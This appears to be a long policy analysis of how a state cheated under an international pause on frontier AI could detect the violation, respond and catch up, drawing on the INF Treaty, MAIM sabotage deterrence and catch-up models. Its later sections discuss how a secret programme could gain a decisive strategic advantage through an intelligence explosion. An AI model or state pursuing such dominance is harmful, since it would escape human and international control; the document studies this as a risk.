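The dates up to 2014 come mainly from Gordon's *US Says Russia Violated Arms Treaty* (2014), and the later ones from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

The United States spent the first several years confirming the violation. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained the delay at a December 2015 hearing, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *One Year Later* (2016). She said American intelligence had seen a new cruise missile in 2008 but had no reason to think it was for use on land. Analysts gathered evidence that it was land-based only as the tests continued. An outside analyst suggested two other explanations in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In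 Violation Of INF Treaty*. Intelligence agencies might have disagreed about the missile's capability, or Russia might not have flown it beyond the limit until 2012 or 2013. Coats's later account of the tests is evidence against the second explanation.

Officials may also have had a political reason for caution. The Senate approved New START in December 2010 with only a few votes to spare, and Smith believes it would have rejected the treaty if it had known what Russia was doing. Gottemoeller told the hearing that officials did not know either at the time.

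Even after late 2011, the US government took more than two years to accuse Russia. By January 2014 it had told its NATO allies about the tests but was not ready to call them a violation, according to the Atlantic Council's *US Disclosed to NATO that Russia is Testing New Missile*. The State Department said that month that several agencies were still reviewing the question, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia denied everything, made accusations of its own and asked for more information. Coats thinks it wanted to learn how the Americans had found out. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its Russian name in late 2017.

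Choosing a response was also slow. The American military assessed the threat in 2014, and officials then reviewed a range of options. Allies in Europe and Asia wanted the treaty to survive. *U.S. Broadens Response on INF Treaty* (Reif, 2016) describes how, by the end of 2015, the administration had folded the violation into a wider response to Russia's conduct in Europe. Ted Poe, a Republican congressman, complained at the hearing that Russia had faced no consequences in seven years. Gottemoeller answered that public exposure had hurt Russia, which could not expand the programme openly without confirming the charge, but Russia deployed the missile a year later.

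Legal procedure took up much of the last year before the United States left the INF Treaty. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, and Washington then had to give six months' notice of withdrawal. The parties to an AI agreement could shorten this step by allowing a state to suspend its obligations at once if another party cheats.

The detection lag was about six years, counted from the first tests to the public accusation, and the response delay was another five. A follower that could overtake a paused leader in 12 months would have done so long before those 11 years were up. A secret programme with 500,000 chips, moving at about 7 percent of full pace, would have made roughly nine months of full-pace progress in the same period.

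But the United States could wait without much military risk. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told the 2015 hearing that existing American forces were sufficient, since the treaty did not limit cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. In early 2017 James Mattis, then awaiting confirmation as defense secretary, also wrote that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. A government that feared a rival's decisive lead in AI would have much stronger reasons to hurry. It would still have to interpret ambiguous evidence, protect its sources and persuade its allies, which caused much of the delay over the 9M729.

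### The responses to an AI violation

A cheated state's options range from inaction and renegotiation, through diplomatic pressure and sanctions, to retaliatory breaches and military action, according to a checklist by the National Institute for Public Policy (2018), an American think tank. Under an AI restraint agreement, the main options are demanding an inspection, imposing sanctions, restarting development and attacking the rival's secret programme.

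A government can demand an inspection within hours, with little risk of war. But the demand also warns the violator, which may use the time before inspectors arrive to move chips or erase records. A treaty can limit stalling by setting a deadline. Smith suggested that the United States treat any procedural delay or interference with New START inspections, even if unavoidable, as a violation of the warhead limit. An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule, though it would be better to excuse unavoidable delays. If a state then refused an inspection, its rival could treat the refusal as a violation and respond, even if nobody learned what was in the building.

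Sanctions take time to work after they are announced. Scher and colleagues propose that the parties use trade sanctions, visa bans and export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Cutting off chips would do little against a programme that already had its chips and needed only six months. It would hurt a ten-year programme much more, because old chips fail and the violator would want better ones. China also makes some of its own chips, so the United States could not cut it off completely.

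Sanctions also need support from allies, some of whom may not feel threatened. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A country with no frontier AI companies might likewise see a secret Chinese or American programme as someone else's problem. Still, sanctions sometimes help. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said they played an important part in getting its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted.

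A state that has been cheated can restart its own development without anyone's consent. This limits the damage even if nobody knows where the secret programme is, because the rival is no longer the only side advancing. But it risks putting both sides in the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, probably with less trust than before.

Sabotage can be faster than any of these if spies or hackers already have access to the site. Otherwise they have to find the site first, and gaining access may take months. An air strike needs less preparation inside the target but could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues would keep the option of disrupting a dangerous project if other measures failed.

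### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence centred on sabotage. They argue that a great power would see a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and would wreck the project before it succeeded. If both sides expect this, neither has much to gain from trying.

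Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a situation in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. A government might start by spying on a project and secretly spoiling its training runs. It could then move to overt cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. To keep such a confrontation from turning into a general war, the three want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that no bid for dominance is under way.

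"Superintelligence Strategy" describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as the situation the major AI powers are already in, so it doesn't require a treaty. But a state that had signed a restraint agreement could use MAIM's threat of sabotage to enforce it.

Critics doubt that states could detect the AI work they are supposed to deter. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counts of chips and data centres can miss an important advance in methods. A government might then act too late, or attack a project that posed no danger. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think frontier projects are hard to hide from a capable intelligence service because the projects are large and poorly secured, and that a threat can deter even if the state making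 it has imperfect information.

That reply is fairly convincing for today's AI companies, but less so for a programme that a state has hidden from the start, with its own staff and sites. Sabotage, like any other response, would then come after years of searching.

Other objections concern the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the threat is to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, perhaps on a nuclear power's territory, based on an estimate of what a rival's AI project will soon be able to do, and the rival may not believe that it would. Nobody has defined the point at which a project becomes intolerable, so each side could misjudge how far it can go. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they never meant the nuclear parallel to be exact. In their view, an uncertain threshold can still make a government cautious, and rivals can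 clarify it by talking and by starting with limited measures.

An uncertain threshold for responding may well deter a cautious government, but it also makes accidents more likely. A restraint agreement would help because it could specify which training runs and how many undeclared chips would justify a response.

Sabotage may only delay a secret project, since its staff can restore copies of their work and repair the machines. A delay still helps the state that was cheated. If that state needs six months to restart its own programme and can disable the secret one for four of them, it cuts its exposure from six months to two. It would have to judge whether that was worth the risk of war.

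### What sets the speed of a restart

A state that has paused needs staff, chips, data and power to start training again. It can prepare them at the same time, so the restart takes as long as the slowest one. Suppose that chips and power are available immediately, the data need a month of work, the researchers need two months to reassemble and engineers need four months to reconnect the machines. The restart would then take four months, and bringing the researchers back sooner would not shorten it. These numbers are invented, because nobody has tried to restart a national AI programme after a long pause.

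The form of the agreement affects all four. If it lets data centres keep serving customers, the chips stay in working order and the power stays connected. If the parties have scrapped chips, the cheated state has to make new ones and perhaps build somewhere to put them. Some safeguards also slow a restart. Scher and Thiergart's limits on the flow of data between groups of chips would make secret training inefficient, but an honest state would have to remove them before it could train a large model again.

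Data and code are easy to store, although a state whose rival has found better methods may need to revise both. Staff are harder to keep ready. After several years of a full pause, many researchers would have taken other jobs, and those who remained would be out of practice. A government could keep teams together on safety research or permitted small models, and have them rehearse a restart on paper. It would also need funding and legal authority already in place, so that restarting didn't have to wait for a new law.

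The INF Treaty offers a rough parallel. In December 2017, 20 months before the treaty ended, the United States began research on its own ground-launched missile, within the treaty's limits. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, it flew a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 km. A test is far from a deployed force, but the Pentagon could hardly have tested a missile so soon if it had waited for the withdrawal to start work.

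Being ready to restart work also makes it easier to cheat. A government with a practised team, stored data and plenty of chips can begin a secret programme as quickly as it can respond to a rival's. It also has an innocent explanation for its preparations. Outsiders who see researchers gathering near a data centre may not be able to tell whether they are rehearsing a lawful restart or carrying out a forbidden one.

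In criticizing New START, Smith described the same danger that Schelling saw among disarmed nuclear powers. Each side could quickly load spare warheads in a crisis, so each had a reason to do it first. Two states that could restart frontier training within days would face similar pressure to restart first.

A state that keeps its reserve of chips in a data centre under constant inspection can restart openly on the day the agreement fails, but it can't easily use those chips for a secret programme. Hidden chips are far more useful for cheating. An agreement could therefore let both sides keep restart teams and large clusters in monitored places, and forbid them anywhere else. This would favour an honest state over a secret violator. It would offer little protection against a state that expelled the inspectors and restarted openly, although the other state would know at once and could restart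 too.

### False alarms

A government that responds quickly to every alarm will sometimes respond to a violation that never happened. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, partly because of yellow spots known as "yellow rain". Independent scientists later argued that the spots were bee droppings. Roberts says the episode convinced many American allies that they could not trust Washington's evidence. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and it never persuaded its critics that the factory had made weapons. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, largely over suspected weapons programmes, and found no stockpiles.

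Roberts adds that other governments may dispute evidence of cheating partly because arguing is easier than helping to punish the cheater. But each mistaken warning makes the next one easier to dismiss, even if it is true.

Even with good monitoring, many alarms can be false if violations are rare. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of cheating in any year. Investigators catch 45 percent of violations within the year, but they also wrongly report a violation in 5 percent of honest years. In 1,000 years, 100 would involve cheating, and 45 of those would produce an alarm. The 900 honest years would also produce 45 alarms. A government that resumed the restricted AI work after every alarm would be wrong half the time, and each mistake would end an agreement that its rival was keeping. Over ten years with an honest rival, it would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

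A further inspection would help separate true alarms from false ones. If it confirmed 90 percent of the true alarms and wrongly confirmed 20 percent of the false ones, about 40 true alarms and nine false ones would remain, so about 82 percent of confirmed alarms would be true. If the inspection took two months and the violator was moving at half the cheated state's full speed, waiting would set the cheated state back by one month of progress. These figures are invented too, but many governments would probably accept a loss of that size to avoid ending a working agreement by mistake.

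While it checks the evidence, the cheated state can recall staff, prepare data and reconnect its machines, but hold off training until the evidence is firmer. The American measures of December 2017 were also reversible, since Washington said it would end both the sanctions and the missile research if Russia complied. Preparations can also alarm a rival, so the parties should agree beforehand which ones are allowed. An air strike or the destruction of a data centre cannot be undone, so either requires much stronger evidence than recalling staff.

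How long a government can spend checking a suspected violation depends on how fast the violator could advance. In Gan's model, a follower with the same compute as the leader could overtake it in about five weeks if it began cheating two years into a pause. A two-month check would come too late, so the leader would have to resume development on weak evidence or risk losing its lead. If the secret programme had only a small stock of hidden chips and needed ten years to overtake the leader, the leader would lose very little by taking two months to check.

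## How fast the cheated state could catch up

When its response takes effect, the cheated state is advancing again, but it may have fallen behind in the meantime. The time it needs to draw level depends on the size of the deficit and on how much faster it moves than the violator:

catch-up time = L ÷ (v − c)

The cheated state catches up in L / (v − c) months, where L is its deficit in months of progress, v is its pace and c is the violator's pace. Suppose it is three months behind and moves at full pace, while the violator moves at a quarter of that. It closes 0.75 months of the gap every month and catches up in four months. It would need 30 months if the violator moved at nine-tenths of its pace, and it would never catch up if the two paces were equal.

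The violator may speed up once its rival has found it out, because it no longer has to hide and can use its declared data centres as well. So c should be the pace of its whole national effort, unless sabotage or an agreement slows it down. If the violator agreed to stop while its rival caught up, c would be zero and a six-month deficit would take six months to close.

Diffusion also helps whoever is behind. If the cheated state learns enough from the violator to close a share d of the gap each month, then

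catch-up time = ln(1 + dL ÷ (v − c)) ÷ d

This is the formula for overtaking a halted leader, with v − c in place of the follower's own research. When the two paces are equal, only diffusion narrows the gap, which shrinks by the same proportion every month and never reaches zero. The gap halves every ln 2 ÷ d months, or every 5.2 months at the diffusion rate of 13.3 percent a month used earlier for a follower chasing a halted leader.

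### The American lead in late 2026

The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on the risks of AI. It says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, an advantage that researchers would expect to produce a gap of about 13 months by itself. 80,000 Hours attributes the smaller-than-expected gap to distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one.

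*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces these figures to an analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The index combines each model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

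Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, was released in September 2025 and scores 145.3 on the index, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. The Chinese model was therefore about five months behind. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which is several months of progress in either direction, so the average lag over many models is more reliable than the lag of any one of them.

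Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the lag is shorter for open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

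According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and said that the gap had "effectively closed", since the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. That percentage comes from a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. The American model scored 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464, which on the usual scale for such rankings means that people would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. The lag in test scores is a better guide here, because two models can please users almost equally while one is months ahead at difficult work.

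The lag may soon grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation.

The 16 to 1 ratio is harder to establish. Heffernan describes it as an advantage in training compute, while 80,000 Hours applies it to each country's total AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would give a ratio of 16 to 1 if American companies owned a little over 80 percent. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may supply a third of China's compute. Counting them would lower the ratio to about 11 to 1. The Chinese share also excludes American chips that Chinese companies rent, but don't own, in countries such as Malaysia.

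The gap is much wider for newly made chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that if China got no American chips, legally or otherwise, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would.

None of these ratios compares the compute each country spends on frontier research. One Epoch AI researcher guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. The AI Futures Project expected a fivefold American advantage to bring a lead of only three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. After a violation, a government could pool its country's chips. Under Gan's square-root rule, a state that gave its leading project four times as many chips would double that project's pace.

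### Why the current lag is a poor guide

The lag of six and a half months is how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this lag from the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. A cheated state needs to know this catch-up time, which can differ greatly from the lag. Under the square-root rule, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and nothing to copy would move at a quarter of the leader's pace, so it would need 26 months to cover six and a half months of the leader's progress.

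China has kept its lag fairly steady, so its models must be improving about as fast as American ones. If its own research supplies a quarter of that progress, diffusion must supply the other three-quarters. Three-quarters of a month of progress each month is 11.5 percent of a 6.5-month gap, close to the 10.6 percent in Gan's full model. This match only mildly supports his figure, because the calculation borrows his square-root rule.

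ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this kind of following "drafting", after the cyclist who rides close behind another to escape the wind, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. Chinese companies can use methods that American companies have already proven, train on the same specialised data at a lower price, and query American models. Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months, according to Anthropic.

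A secret programme would cut off most of these channels, because it would offer no public model to query and publish no papers or weights. The cheated state could still learn from spies, defectors and perhaps the inspection that exposed the programme. But it would probably close far less than 11 percent of the gap each month, at least until its rival began using the new models openly.

The published lag also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Someone who looked only at released models could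 still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. If American companies hold back better models than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the published one. A secret programme would release nothing, so its rival would have no published lag to measure.

The current figures also describe a follower that has far fewer chips than the leader. If China cheated, the United States would be the one trying to catch up, with 16 times China's compute and much less need to copy.

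### Three worked cases

The cases below use Gan's square-root rule, with invented compute shares and durations. They assume that the cheated state, or victim, needs three months to restart after it finds out about the breach, and that it learns nothing from the violator unless stated otherwise. The victim's full pace is set at 1.

In case A, a weaker rival hides chips worth 1 percent of the victim's compute. The victim finds them after 24 months and restarts three months later. The secret programme moves at √0.01, or a tenth of full pace, so it gains 2.7 months of progress in 27 months. Once the race is open, the rival uses all its chips. If it has a sixteenth of the victim's compute, its pace rises to 0.25, and a victim that started level catches up in

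2.7 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 3.6 months

In case B, the rival has as much compute as the victim and hides a quarter of its own. The victim finds out after nine months. The hidden programme moves at half of full pace, so it gains six months of progress in 12 months. Afterwards both states race at full pace, so the victim never catches up through its own research. With diffusion at 13.3 percent a month, the gap would fall from six months to one in 13.4 months. If the rival leaked a quarter as much, this would take about four and a half years.

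In case C, an equal rival withdraws openly, starts at full pace the same day, and gains three months of progress while the victim restarts. The victim then faces the same difficulty as in case B but is half as far behind. An open withdrawal by a strong rival can therefore do slightly more damage than a weak rival's cheating does over more than two years.

A victim that began six months ahead is much better off. The last column covers the case where the rival also learns from the victim while behind, closing 13.3 percent of the gap each month.

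| Case | Rival's gain | Victim that started level | Victim that started six months ahead | The same, if the rival also learns from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak rival, 1% hidden for 27 months | 2.7 months | 2.7 months behind | 3.3 months ahead | 1.1 months behind |
| B: equal rival, a quarter hidden for 12 months | 6 months | 6 months behind | Level | 2.4 months behind |
| C: equal rival withdraws openly | 3 months | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead | 1.6 months ahead |

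Diffusion makes the largest difference in case A, where it turns the victim's 3.3-month lead into a 1.1-month deficit. The table's figure for this effect is probably too high for a cheating programme with so few chips, unless that programme stole the victim's best model. Even if the deficit were 1.1 months, the victim would make it up in about six weeks.

In case B, the victim can catch up only if it speeds up or the violator slows down. If sabotage permanently disabled half of the violator's total compute, the violator's pace would fall to 0.71, and the victim would close the six-month gap in about 20 months. If the victim instead pooled its chips to quadruple the compute of its leading project, and the violator did not, the victim would move twice as fast and close the gap in only six months. But the violator would have a strong incentive to pool its chips too.

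Cutting off a weak rival's chip supply achieves much less. If the victim in case A somehow removed two-thirds of its rival's compute, its own catch-up time would fall only from 3.6 to 3.2 months.

These results depend on the square-root rule, and the Institute for Progress's figures suggest a different one. If a fourfold compute disadvantage puts a follower about 6.5 months behind and a 16-fold one puts it 13 months behind, then a follower with a fixed share of the leader's compute has a constant lag. Under the square-root rule, it would fall further behind every month unless it could copy the leader. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

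Under this alternative, a programme with 1 percent of the victim's compute would run about 22 months behind an open, full-scale effort. Over the 27 months of case A, the rival would gain about five months, twice as much as before. In case B it would gain 5.5 months, hardly any different. Both figures are on the high side because they assume that the hidden stock of chips grows as fast as an open one. For equal rivals, the two rules also give the same result for the aftermath, since a gap between states with the same compute and methods does not close by itself.

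### If better AI speeds up research

So far, each secret programme has moved at a constant pace. Suppose instead that its pace doubles with every six months of progress, because its better models help to build their successors. In case B, after a gain of g months, the pace is

0.5 × 2^(g/6)

Adding up the progress over t months gives

g = −6 × log₂(1 − 0.0578t)

where 0.0578 is 0.5 × ln 2 ÷ 6. After 12 months, the gain is 10.2 months of progress instead of six. Three months later it would be 17.4. At 17.3 months, well before the average nuclear or military programme described earlier came to light, the expression inside the logarithm reaches zero and the gain becomes infinite.

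No real programme could make infinite progress. Experiments take time and chips have limited capacity, so the doubling would have to slow at some point. The formula is useful as a warning that a state may lose far more from a late discovery than from an early one, but it is not a sound way to predict when a breakthrough will happen.

In this version of case B, the victim restarts at a pace of 1, while the violator, now free to use all its compute, has reached a pace of 3.3. The gap in months of progress therefore grows, even though the two states have the same number of chips. In calendar time, however, the victim reaches each new level six months after the violator, because the violator's twelve months at half capacity took it as far as six months at full capacity would have.

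An existing lead helps more in these conditions. A rival six months behind would start with less capable models, and its hidden chips would let it advance at a quarter of full pace instead of half. Without diffusion, it would gain 3.7 months in the year and still be 2.3 months behind.

Whether the assumption is realistic depends on when the agreement begins. If the parties stopped at the start of Gan's 18-month race, his equations imply that research productivity would double only after about 24 months of progress, measured at the pace when they stopped. The gain in case B would then be 6.6 months, not much more than with a constant pace. If they stopped 12 months into the race, the doubling would take about six months of progress, as in the calculation above. METR's evidence supports some acceleration. It found that the pace had roughly doubled since October 2025 and that AI's own contribution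 to research probably accounted for most of the change. But METR's estimate has a wide range, and a single doubling cannot show whether later ones would come as quickly.

### An overtaken leader can still finish first

A state that loses its lead during a pause can still finish first. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower starts cheating on the first day of a 36-month pause, and the leader doesn't resume development until the pause expires. The follower overtakes the leader after 12 months, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6.

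The leader recovers so quickly because its chips multiplied during the pause. After three years it has 64 times as much compute and eight times the research capacity. Work that would have taken it 18 months at the start of the pause now takes 3.6. The follower has more chips too, but once it takes the lead it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13.1 percent of the leader's pace at the same date and level of capability. By Gan's equations, the leader restarts ten months behind, measured by its own rate of progress at the start of the pause, and catches up in about two months.

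This result holds only if the follower is weak. Under the square-root rule, a follower working at 13.1 percent of the leader's pace has one fifty-eighth of the leader's compute. At the current compute ratio of 16 to 1, the follower's own research would run at 25 percent of the leader's pace, and by Gan's equations the follower would finish first, at about month 38. If the leader discovered the programme and restarted after 24 months, it would finish at about month 30.5 and win again.

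The leader in Gan's model may also have suffered harm before it recovered. Its rival had the more capable AI for two years, and Gan does not model how the rival might have used it.

### Catching up in the past

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Spies had given Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved a year or two. It still took the Soviet Union much of those four years to obtain uranium and build a reactor and a plant to produce plutonium, which stolen documents could not replace. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the United States already had well over a hundred.

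Unless the agreement had required it to scrap its chips, a cheated AI power would already have most of the physical equipment it needed, so it should catch up faster than the Soviet Union did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines how developers with little compute compete with those that have more, gives closer parallels. After Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, other researchers nearly matched its performance within seven months. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, the following January.

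The developers of AlphaFold 2 and o1 announced their success, and outsiders could see how well the systems performed. But a government that had found only a hidden data centre might not know how far ahead its rival was or which methods had worked. Without a reliable value for L, it would have to choose between racing ahead with its old methods and taking time to learn the new ones.

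## Whether a secret lead could become decisive

All these catch-up times assume that the violator leaves its rival free to catch up. With a large enough lead, it might prevent this, for instance by disabling the rival's data centres or threatening it with weapons it cannot stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered such leads in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to give their holder "complete world domination".

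The term describes what the holder could do, so a government with such an advantage might still be too cautious or scrupulous to use it, or might try and fail. In an agreement between two states, a smaller lead could be enough to ruin the cheated state, because the violator would only need to be able to disarm or coerce that one rival.

### How a lead of months could grow

Bostrom's argument has four steps. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out the first three in more detail.

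1. AI improves at a speed that depends on the effort going into it, which he calls optimization power, and on how hard further improvement is, which he calls recalcitrance. The speed is the first divided by the second.
2. As AI approaches human level, the effort grows, because success attracts investment and developers buy more hardware. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, AI does most of the work of improving itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.
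3. If recalcitrance doesn't rise as fast as the effort, AI could go from human level to far beyond it within days, months or a few years. Bostrom thinks this likelier than a transition that takes decades.
4. Rival projects in a difficult field are often months or years apart. The first to pass the crossover could therefore finish before the second reached it.

A lead of a given length is worth more the faster the leader is moving. In AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI takes over all research, which then runs 50 times faster than it did when the scenario was published, according to Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*. At that speed, a two-month lead would equal about eight years of progress at the earlier pace. This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 50, which is a forecast. If AI only doubled the speed of research, a two-month lead would equal four months of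 progress at the earlier pace.

Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to treaties before Bostrom's book appeared. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed a transition too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise, and asked how useful the history of nuclear weapons is as a guide to it. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that a state only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. They thought a gap that large was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than a one-generation lead would be.

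Long gaps between rivals have been common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had scientists in it. Shulman and Armstrong also argued that states can punish a nuclear violation after they discover it, but that a state that had secretly gone through an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore the punishment.

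Sceptics ask how one project could improve faster than the rest of the world combined. One example in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, was a team with a billion-dollar budget, which would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. One participant replied that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the main armies or steal wealth faster than others created it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that a firm that rich would probably have its assets confiscated. But he agreed that very fast progress could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

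The sceptics' objection is weaker under a restraint agreement. The violator would be a state, whose assets are much harder to confiscate than a firm's, and its main rival would have agreed to stop advancing. Secrecy would also provide the surprise in Christiano's exception. On the other hand, the violator would have few new ideas to borrow from rivals that had stopped.

### If the transition takes years

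Kokotajlo (2019), who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a gradual transition could produce a decisive advantage. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he imagined the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, so a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

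The German example is weaker than it looks, because the world of 1910 could not have supplied an army of 1939 with all the fuel and parts it needed. But Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). As progress speeds up, both the lead a project needs and the lead it has get shorter. Suppose a project is a year ahead, and then public discoveries make everyone ten times faster. Its rival can now cover the same ground in little more than a month. A project keeps its full year's lead only if it makes its progress alone and shares none of it.

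Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a lead of that length would be decisive if a project could keep it. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he did not expect a company to do so.

A secret programme during a pause comes close to the case where the lead lasts. The violator shares nothing, and nobody else is publishing discoveries that would help its rival keep up. If an equal rival gained six months in secret, as in the worked case above, it would still be about six months ahead while both states raced on. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how much can happen in six months, which in turn depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

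### The software feedback loop

A secret programme cannot easily add chips, so any acceleration has to come from better algorithms running on the chips it already has. If AI does all the research, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, which helps find the next improvement. But the easy discoveries usually come first, so each improvement tends to need more research than the one before.

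The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double efficiency once more, the programme has to multiply that total by 2^(1/r), but it now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

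| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 96 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Below that, AI may still do research much faster than people could, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The threshold is higher if researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI workers. If research speed rose only with the square root of software efficiency, for example, r would have to be above 2.

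Nobody can measure r for a fully automated laboratory, because none exists, so forecasters extrapolate from research that people have done. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that a software feedback loop had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. Their estimate assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. It also depends on guesses about how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly discoveries become harder, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

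Three years of progress in one year would alarm a rival that had paused, but it is far slower than the 50-fold speed in AI 2027. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth 18 months of progress at the old pace. Even so, governments might struggle to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that change on this scale would leave human institutions no time for slow trial and error.

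METR found a doubling of pace and attributed it mostly to AI's help with research. This is the best evidence so far that the loop exists, but it is weak evidence about the value of r. AI companies have kept adding chips and still employ human researchers, so the pace could rise even if r were below 1. To tell whether r is below 1, someone would have to hold the number of chips constant and see whether successive improvements still came faster. A secret programme would be running that experiment, and neither state could be confident of the result in advance.

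### What secrecy costs the programme

Lack of compute is the secret programme's worst handicap, and a feedback loop does not remove it. The programme with 500,000 hidden chips, running at 7 percent of full pace, could accelerate in the same way, but everything would take 14 times as long. Even if its stock of chips grew as fast as everyone else's, Gan's 18-month race would take it about 21 years. The last three months of that race, which cover half the distance, would take three and a half years. An equal rival that hid a quarter of its chips would cover that final stretch in only six months.

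The first programme would therefore not end in a sudden leap, and investigators would have years to notice it. The second programme is much more dangerous, because a six-month delay in detecting it would be enough for its lead to become decisive.

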